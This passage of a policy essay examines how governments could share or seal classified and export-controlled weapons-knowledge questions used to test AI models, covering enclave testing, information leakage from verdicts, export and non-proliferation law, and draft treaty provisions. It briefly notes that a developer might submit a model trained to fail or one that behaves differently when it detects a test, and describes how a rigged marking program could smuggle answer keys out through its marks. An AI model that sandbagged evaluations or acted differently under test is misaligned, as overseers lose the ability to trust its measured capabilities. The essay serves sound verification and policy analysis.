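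- AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. For a weapons test, the graders would be reading the transcripts that export law makes hardest to share.
- The model was small enough for one graphics processor. The largest models need clusters of them, which the researchers plan to try next.

Grading is probably the most important difference between warhead inspections and sealed AI tests. If only a verdict may leave the machine, a program has to grade the answers inside it. This is easy for multiple-choice questions but much harder for three pages of reasoning about process X, an imaginary step in making a weapon. A second AI model could do the grading, but the parties would have to rely on it without anyone being able to see its mistakes.

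Cryptography might replace some of the trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one to certify how well a model performs on chosen text without revealing its weights. The developer first commits to the model, so it cannot substitute another one afterwards. Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only some of the model's operations, and the leading models are far larger. The method also seems unable to keep the test secret from the developer, who computes the proof and would presumably have to see the test.

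### How much a result can reveal

A verdict reveals less than a list of marks, and the difference can be measured in bits. One bit is the most that anyone can learn from a single yes-or-no answer. If a machine can release *N* different results, one run reveals at most log₂ *N* bits. For a test of 100 items:

| What the machine releases | Possible results | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One overall pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
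| The exact total | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| A pass or fail for each item | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |

A pass/fail verdict often conveys less than one bit of information. If everyone is already 90% sure that a model will pass, the verdict conveys about 0.47 bits on average. A developer that learns its model failed item 57 also learns little about weapons if it doesn't know what the item contains.

The upper limit matters if someone has rigged the marking program. Suppose the United States supplies secret answer keys for a joint test and another country writes the marking program. A rigged program could ignore the model's answers and use the 100 marks as a code. Five bits can represent 32 symbols, enough for the alphabet and a space. The message "IMPURITY Q METHOD R" has 19 characters and needs 95 bits, so one set of marks could carry the whole answer key for process X. If the machine released only an overall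 verdict, the same message would take 95 runs.

Repeated pass-or-fail verdicts can reveal a test's answers, as repeated total scores can, even if the program works as intended. If a model scores one point below the pass mark and changing one answer turns the fail into a pass, the new answer must be right. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) warns more generally that people can sometimes infer sensitive data from summarised results. Limiting the number of runs is therefore as important as limiting what each run releases.

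### Whether a sealed test abroad is an export

Suppose an American developer encrypts the biological version of process X, including its answer key, and sends it to a sealed machine at an institute in São Paulo. The machine decrypts the answer key, marks a model's answers and releases a verdict. The developer may have exported the answer key even though nobody in Brazil has read it.

The EAR do not treat an end-to-end encrypted transfer of unclassified technology as an export, but BIS requires the data to stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, or to the edge of the recipient's secure system in its own country. Nobody may give a third party the means to decrypt it. The sections on this exclusion do not mention enclaves.

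The developer can reasonably argue that it needs no licence. The key stays encrypted until it reaches the institute's machine, where only the chip can decrypt it. The EAR define a "release" as an inspection or exchange that reveals technology to a foreign person, and a properly sealed machine reveals nothing. BIS's 2016 position that potential access is not a release also supports the argument.

BIS could argue that the exclusion covers sending and storing encrypted technology, but not decrypting and using it. An export includes any transmission out of the United States "in any manner", whether or not anyone reads what arrives. On this view, the developer has sent the answer key to Brazil as soon as the chip decrypts it. Naming the developer as the recipient looks worse, even though the rules allow the sender and recipient to be the same person, because the data would then be decrypted in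 São Paulo, outside the developer's own country. Relying on the exclusion without written advice from BIS would be risky.

The ITAR exclusion is narrower. According to eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, the intended recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States or somebody who already has authorisation. The Brazilian institute is none of these. If the virus had been modified for military use, the developer would need State Department approval for the institute before it could use the exclusion, which would then be of little use.

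Neither exclusion would help with a machine in China or Russia, because both countries are on the lists of places where the sender may not intentionally store the encrypted data.

A simpler course is to keep the machine in the United States, so that the test never crosses a border. A foreign institute could check the enclave's signed report from abroad and receive the verdict, which on its own is probably not controlled. Foreign reviewers could also read the marking program if its authors kept the answers in a separate encrypted file. The disadvantage is that foreign developers would have to send their weights to the United States, with any permission their own governments required.

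Both exclusions apply only to unclassified information, so they do not cover classified questions, however strong the encryption. If NNSA's questions included Restricted Data, it could send them to a sealed machine abroad only under an agreement for cooperation, which in practice probably means Britain. The Trilateral Initiative avoided this problem because the secret material and the measuring equipment would have stayed in the host country, and inspectors would have received only an unclassified yes or no. A sealed AI test using classified nuclear questions could work the same way inside an American secure facility. Officials would have to decide in advance that the verdict was unclassified, preferably before anyone knew whether the model had passed.

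### What the other parties must take on trust

A sealed test can prove which program ran on which model with which questions, but not that the questions were any good. A government that wanted its own companies' models to pass could supply easy questions or an answer key with deliberate mistakes. The reference plutonium from the Trilateral Initiative suggests a partial check, in which the parties run the sealed test on one model they all know is weak and another they all know is strong. If both models received the same verdict, something would be wrong. This check would catch a useless test but could miss one that was only slightly lenient.

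The initialization problem also applies to AI tests, because a developer could submit a weaker model than the one it sells, or one trained to fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests certifying that the code in the test matches the code the developer uses elsewhere, and running both the test and the public service in enclaves so that the weights can be compared too. These checks would reveal a substitution, but not a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. They would also require inspecting the developer's ordinary operations, not just the test.

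According to the same paper, secure testing is nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but existing hardware is probably not secure enough for international verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one possible attack, in which a country builds a cluster that mixes trustworthy chips with malicious ones. Even if all the chips are trustworthy, the country hosting the machine has plenty of time to attack it physically.

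Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. That risk may be small between two companies with a contract, but it is much larger in a treaty between rivals, because Google, Intel and NVIDIA, which provided the cloud and the chips for the pilot, are all American companies that the US government can pressure. China would have good reason to doubt a verdict from their equipment, and the United States would have as much reason to keep its answer keys out of a Chinese machine. Running the test twice, on one machine from each side, would help to expose a false verdict, but each country would first have to load its secrets into hardware that the other had built.

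## What the cases share and what a treaty would have to say

A government that distrusts a sealed machine will ask to read at least some of the questions. A treaty would therefore have to state who may read which questions, and each party would have to change its own law to match. Earlier disputes over weapons knowledge show which changes governments have been willing to make.

### How the cases compare

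| Case | What triggered the restriction | Who could lift it | Who qualified | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Progressive, 1979 | Content that fitted the definition of Restricted Data | The Energy Department | Nobody | The substance of the article, through another newspaper |
| NNSA's tests of Claude, since 2024 | Classified questions | The Energy Department | Anthropic, in part | General metrics and a list of risk indicators |
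| Foreign experts in US biology tests | Content and the reader's nationality | Commerce or State | Mostly nationals of Australia Group countries | Potentially the whole item |
| Dutch bird flu paper, 2012 | A pathogen on the EU's list | The Dutch government | Health experts in Geneva, then everyone | The full findings |
| US–UK tests of AI models, 2024 | None reported | Not applicable | Both institutes | Methods and findings |
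| June 2026 export order | A letter naming two models | Commerce | Some American organisations, then everyone | Access to the models |
| US–UK agreement, 1958 | Restricted Data | The President, if Congress did not object | Britain | Information on weapon design |
| Exemption for chemical weapons inspectors | Content on the EAR list | Commerce, by regulation | The OPCW | Some technology, for training and inspections |
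| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | Secret properties of weapon parts | Nobody needed to | IAEA inspectors, had it come into use | Yes-or-no answers |

Most of these restrictions depended on what the information would let someone do. The main exception was the June 2026 order, which named two models.

Government departments could lift most of the restrictions without a vote in a legislature. But the United States could share weapon designs with Britain only after Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act. In the American cases, a signed treaty was never enough by itself. The 2007 defence trade treaties needed an implementing law, and chemical weapons inspectors rely on a Commerce Department regulation.

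Britain qualified because it was an ally that already had nuclear weapons. The OPCW qualified, even though China and Russia belong to it, because its inspectors had a narrow job and the know-how was unclassified. Russian officials received no more than a set of yes-or-no answers from a measurement of a real American weapon part.

Information as detailed as an answer key clearly crossed a border with official permission in only two of the cases, the 1958 agreement and the bird flu paper. In the other cases, governments mostly sent something less revealing. The table below applies this experience to each class of test content under US law.

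| Class of content | Barrier | Legal act that would lift it | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Secret from creation; no exchange with other states by default | Declassification, an agreement for cooperation, or a treaty that overrides the Act | The 1958 US–UK agreement |
| Other classified information | The President's classification rules | A release decision, under a security agreement with the recipient | The security arrangements behind the 1958 agreement |
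| ITAR technical data | State Department authorisation for almost any foreign person | A licence, or an exemption that includes chemical and biological agents | The AUKUS exemption, which excludes those agents |
| EAR technology | A Commerce licence for some content and countries | A licence, or a new licence exception | The exemption for chemical weapons inspectors |
| Public material | None on the content itself | None | The WMDP benchmark |

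Sharing unclassified know-how on enriching uranium requires separate approval from the Secretary of Energy. A single item can fall into more than one class and then needs every permission that applies.

Only the last row works for every country today. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how Amazon tested the model on 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions from WMDP.

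### How draft AI treaties handle secret tests

A treaty could avoid much of this trouble by defining covered models by the amount of computation used to train them, rather than by a test. The fullest example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Inspectors can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips and how long they ran, without knowing anything about weapons.

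Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so the draft creates a technical body that may test models to see whether the limits need revising. The body's own officials would run the tests. Parties might learn which tests the officials ran and receive a summary of the results, which is close to a results-only arrangement.

However, a separate article requires the body to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates", without filtering it. If NNSA contributed a nuclear answer key, China could claim a copy. The American government might reply that the article covers information about compliance, whereas the tests serve to revise the limits, but the broad wording makes that argument risky. The head of the body could also release details to the public if that might reduce the chance of human extinction. No American administration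 is likely to hand over a classified question on these terms.

Scher and colleagues discuss born secrecy, deemed exports and the ITAR as tools for containing dangerous AI research. Their articles on testing and information sharing do not explain what a party should do if the same laws forbid it to contribute a test question.

Other proposals leave a similar gap. Under the proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), government institutes would share their results confidentially with partners and probably publish them with some details removed. That suits allies, who already trust each other's testing, but a government that doubts the results would have little to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that, where secure hardware is unavailable, international inspectors could watch a developer run its tests.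 An inspector who watches closely enough to be useful will probably see the questions, and seeing them counts as a release of any controlled information they contain.

Redaction works better for some tests than others. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that full transcripts help outside evaluators find faulty methods, and suggests that developers redact sensitive passages that are not core to the result. In a weapons test, the sensitive passages are often core to the result. For example, if impurity Q and method R are redacted from a transcript about process X, evaluators have nothing left to grade.

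### Provisions for sharing a test

A treaty that relied on an agreed test would need provisions along these lines:

1. Each party shall contribute test items and shall make them available in the form that their class requires.
2. Every party may read *open* items, which contain only public knowledge. Named and cleared readers may read *limited* items, which contain controlled know-how. Nobody outside the contributing state may read *sealed* items, which contain knowledge of weapon design or an equally dangerous secret. A transcript has the same class as its item until a reviewer changes it.
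3. A recipient shall protect a limited item at least as strictly as the contributor does.
4. A recipient shall use items only to test models and to check the test. It shall not train models on them, use them in a weapons programme or pass them on without the contributor's consent. Parties that lawfully hold the same item may discuss it with each other.
5. A contributor shall supply its sealed items for use in a machine that releases only an agreed verdict, after an agreed maximum number of runs. The verdict shall be unclassified, whatever it is.
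6. Before the treaty binds it, each party shall pass the laws needed to permit these transfers, punish leaks and guarantee the testing body access to the models.

The word "shall" in the first provision matters in American law because a treaty overrides the Atomic Energy Act only if the two conflict. *Agreement Between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' consolidated text of the 1958 agreement, has each government cooperate in accordance with its own laws. That was sensible in 1958, when Congress had just changed the law to allow the exchange, but the same wording in an AI treaty would leave every barrier in place.

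No nuclear power would accept a duty to disclose everything, so the draft requires a party to supply its sealed items for testing but does not require it to let anyone read them.

The classes depend on what an item would help someone do rather than on national labels, which differ and change. The 1958 agreement handles such changes well. A government that updates its terminology notifies the other, and once both agree in writing, they read the old definitions with the new terms. A party might still abuse the system by calling all its questions sealed. The treaty could limit sealed items to, for example, a fifth of the biology questions, but a similar limit for nuclear weapons would probably exclude the most useful questions.

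The rules on security and onward transfer can follow the 1958 agreement fairly closely, which lets the government that supplies information specify which categories of people may see it. Scher and colleagues point to a similar custom among intelligence agencies, which do not pass on shared information without the originator's permission. A treaty with twenty parties must also give each party the right to discuss a test item with others who hold it, because otherwise nobody could settle a dispute about a wrong answer.

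An AI treaty should not copy the clause in the 1958 agreement under which neither government guarantees that the information it supplies is accurate or complete. A weapons laboratory can check a design for itself, but a party to an AI treaty could use such a clause to escape blame for a deliberately wrong answer key. The contributor should certify that its answers are correct to the best of its knowledge. Reviewers would have to consider, before releasing a limited item, that the certification reveals which answer a government believes. Certifying a sealed item reveals almost nothing, since nobody outside reads the answer.

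The parties would also have to agree on what to publish alongside a verdict. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria on matters such as how the developers built and graded the test, how the model performed, and what baseline they compared it with. It treats information as hazardous if it gives details on acquiring a weapon, completing a critical step of an attack, or little-known properties of a specific pathogen. Treaty parties could adopt much of this as an annex but would need a separate version for nuclear tests.

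Withdrawal is harder to handle. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Its scientists would still remember the test answers they had seen, so the duty of secrecy should continue after a state leaves, and contributors should be able to stop sending it new test items as soon as it gives notice. Neither measure would do much against a government that joined in order to collect the answers.

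### What the United States could do by treaty, statute and regulation

Under section 121 of the Atomic Energy Act, a treaty could by itself remove the Act's ban on sharing. It could also commit the President to use existing powers, such as the power to release ordinary classified information or to direct departments to approve export licences.

The treaty probably could not do much more without Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty does not automatically become law that American courts can enforce. Section 121 may avoid that problem, because Congress has already enacted a rule that lets a treaty displace the Act. But lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime or spend public money by itself, so Congress would have to set penalties for leaks and fund secure testing.

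Congress would also have to fill a gap in the law on biology. If a French institute sent an unclassified test question about a virus to an American company, export law would restrict the company from sending it abroad but would not stop the company from publishing it. France would want better protection. A statute could make secrecy a condition of receiving the question, which would raise fewer free-speech problems than a general ban on publishing similar information.

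A general ban would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat classifying private AI research as a prior restraint. They also argue that agencies would need new legislation to license or classify AI work, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts look for clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. An AI treaty that affected the country's largest companies would very likely face that objection.

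The State Department can write some ITAR exemptions by itself, but Congress set the conditions for the AUKUS exemption. A permanent exemption that covered biological weapons data and more countries would be safer if a statute authorized it.

Agencies could do a lot by rule. Commerce could add the testing body to Licence Exception GOV, adopt the safe harbour that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, and confirm in writing that running a sealed test abroad is not an export. The State Department could issue multi-year authorisations for named foreign evaluators. The Energy Department could declassify individual facts, which might turn a sealed item into an open one.

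These steps could begin before negotiations, but later officials could reverse them. A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring notice and consultation before a party restricts the testing body's access to a covered model. The treaty would almost certainly include an exception for emergencies, and Commerce would presumably have invoked it in June 2026.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits sharing

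Even if Congress removed every American barrier, Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would still apply. It prohibits nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and from "in any way" assisting, encouraging or inducing a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

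An answer key is not a weapon, so only the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance is likely to apply. That ban covers help to non-nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that definition, so the ban also covers help to India and Pakistan, although both have nuclear weapons.

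Article I does not appear to stop the United States from showing China the answer key for process X, but it may well stop it from showing Japan the same key. American law and common sense would usually favor sharing with Japan over China.

The treaty does not define "assistance", so it is arguable whether sharing the key counts. On a lenient reading, a government that shares the key in order to test chatbots is not assisting anyone to make a bomb. On a strict reading, the treaty forbids sharing information that would help a weapons programme, whatever the reason for sharing it.

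Government practice favours the strict reading. In a 2010 paper on warhead inspections, Norway and the United Kingdom said that giving inspectors unrestricted access to warheads would breach the treaty, even for disarmament. They reassessed their obligations throughout the project and modelled their mock weapons laboratory on generic elements that any nuclear weapons complex might contain. Test developers could similarly write stand-in questions for other countries to read, though these would show only that the format was fair.

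Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to "seek or receive any assistance" in making nuclear weapons, so Japan too could be accused if it requested the key. Many governments might prefer a verdict to the key for that reason alone.

Only some nuclear questions are affected. Article IV of the NPT supports the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful uses, provided that it conforms with Articles I and II. Under the NPT, states could freely share a question about reactor safety but not one about shaping a bomb's core. Questions about enrichment would be difficult, because the same know-how serves both peaceful and weapons purposes.

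Exchange with Britain has a stronger legal basis. The defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, told Parliament in 2001 that transfers of nuclear material under the 1958 agreement were compatible with Article I because they did not involve weapons or devices (Hansard, 2001). Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor disagrees, arguing in *The prohibition on transfer* that American supplies of key parts for Britain's nuclear forces violate the article. That dispute is about hardware, and sharing a test question with another nuclear-weapon state would be considerably easier to defend than supplying missile components.

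American agreement would not then be enough for Britain to pass the question to Germany. In Hansard (1989), the defence minister Alan Clark described the NPT and the need for American approval as separate limits on Britain's nuclear cooperation with other countries.

Amending the NPT is unrealistic. An amendment must be approved by a majority of parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's governing board, and binds only the states that ratify it. Scher and colleagues note that the parties have never amended the treaty. An AI treaty could instead allow only nationals of the five nuclear-weapon states to handle sealed nuclear items, which resembles Russia's position on inspecting warheads. The other parties would then depend on five governments that have their own reasons to keep the test secret.

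The conventions on biological and chemical weapons also forbid assistance with these weapons, even to countries that already have them. They are less of an obstacle to a genuine testing programme, because both allow defensive and protective work. But a party could still violate them by knowingly giving a test's answer key to a country with a secret weapons programme.

### One test under three designs

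Suppose the treaty limits any model that scores 60% or more on a 200-item test written mostly by Americans. A model scores 142, or 71%:

| Content | Items | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Public material | 120 | 96 |
| EAR technology | 50 | 30 |
| ITAR technical data | 15 | 8 |
| Other classified information | 10 | 6 |
| Restricted Data on weapon design | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 142 |

Each government wants to confirm that the model reached the limit of 120 marks. The treaty's design determines how many test items each government can read. The figures below assume that the United States grants every permission the design requires.

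| Design | Britain reads | Japan reads | China reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exchange | 200 | 195 | 200 |
| Exchange among cleared allies | 200 | 195 | 120 |
| Results only | 120 | 120 | 120 |

A government that can read *r* items and confirms *c* marks on them knows that the true total lies between *c* and *c* + (200 − *r*). Japan can read everything except the five nuclear items and confirms 140 marks, so the total is between 140 and 145. Japan can therefore be certain that the model exceeds the limit, even if the United States lied about all five.

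China can confirm 96 marks from the public items alone. The true total could be from 96 to 176, so China has to trust someone else's marking of the remaining 80 items. If the model had answered all 120 public items correctly, China could have confirmed the verdict without reading the others.

This suggests that a wide group of parties could share a verdict if the readable questions were worth enough of the marks. But a single total is a poor measure of danger, because a model could be very good at chemistry and useless for building a bomb. Governments would probably want a separate limit for each type of weapon. If the nuclear limit were three out of five, Japan could not check it at all.

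Full exchange gives the best check, but the United States would have to give its rivals weapon-design information, and the NPT would still bar Japan from reading the five questions. I would be surprised if any government with nuclear weapons proposed it.

Sharing test items among cleared allies is much more practical. Britain might receive the nuclear items under the 1958 agreement, and the State Department could authorise the ITAR items. The parties could begin with the biology items while they negotiated the rest. Such a group could set limits for its own companies but would have trouble persuading China to accept them.

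Results only is the design that could include China. All parties would read the 120 public items, and a sealed machine would mark the other 80. Each party could also check the machine by marking the model's 120 public answers itself. If the machine's total for those items was not 96, something would be wrong. A correct total would show that the marking program worked on those questions, but not that the answers to the other 80 were right.

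### Whether governments should lower the barriers

A good answer key is in effect a short, expert-checked lesson in making a weapon. If a copy leaks, nobody can recall it, and no update can fix the leak the way a software update fixes a leaked computer vulnerability, because the chemistry of process X will be the same in fifty years. Someone could also train a model on the leaked key and distribute the model.

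A single fact can matter. Mark and Scher quote Quist's account of how, early in the Second World War, scientists voluntarily withheld an American finding that graphite worked well in nuclear reactors. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Germany's programme had other problems, so the secret may not have decided the outcome. But a weapons-knowledge test contains questions like "Does graphite work?", which have one-word answers.

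The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If each country that holds a key has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is about 10% with one country, 18% with two, and 87% with twenty. The 1% is an assumption, but twenty copies would be less safe than two at any plausible level of security.

One argument for lowering the barriers is that governments would find it hard to accept limits that depend on a test they cannot read. Shoker and colleagues observe that states rarely limit their own capabilities without guarantees that their adversaries will do the same. If a country cannot read the test, it cannot tell whether the country that wrote it chose questions that its own companies' models would fail, so that they escape the limit. The problem is more serious when the penalties are severe. Scher and colleagues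 would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes against a state that pursued superintelligence in breach of their treaty. No government could easily accept or justify such measures because of a score on questions that only its rival had seen.

Secrecy may also protect less as models improve. If a public model can already explain how to get past step 4, keeping the answer key from British officials does little to stop a determined user. The user could still use the key to check whether the model is right, so withholding it matters more when the answer is hard to test. A claim about growing a virus may be testable in an ordinary laboratory, while checking a claim about a bomb's core may take a national weapons programme.

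The argument for lowering the barriers seems strongest for exchanges between close allies, where a few extra readers would greatly improve the test. It is weakest for weapon designs, especially now that a sealed machine could at least provide a verdict. The present law's strictness does not match the danger. It is strictest about nuclear weapons, even though their makers also need plutonium or enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain, and most relaxed about biology, where a small group with the right instructions might need much less. A treaty that copied the American categories would keep a harmless compilation of old bomb physics secret but allow a recipe for a dangerous virus to be sent to 42 other countries without a licence.
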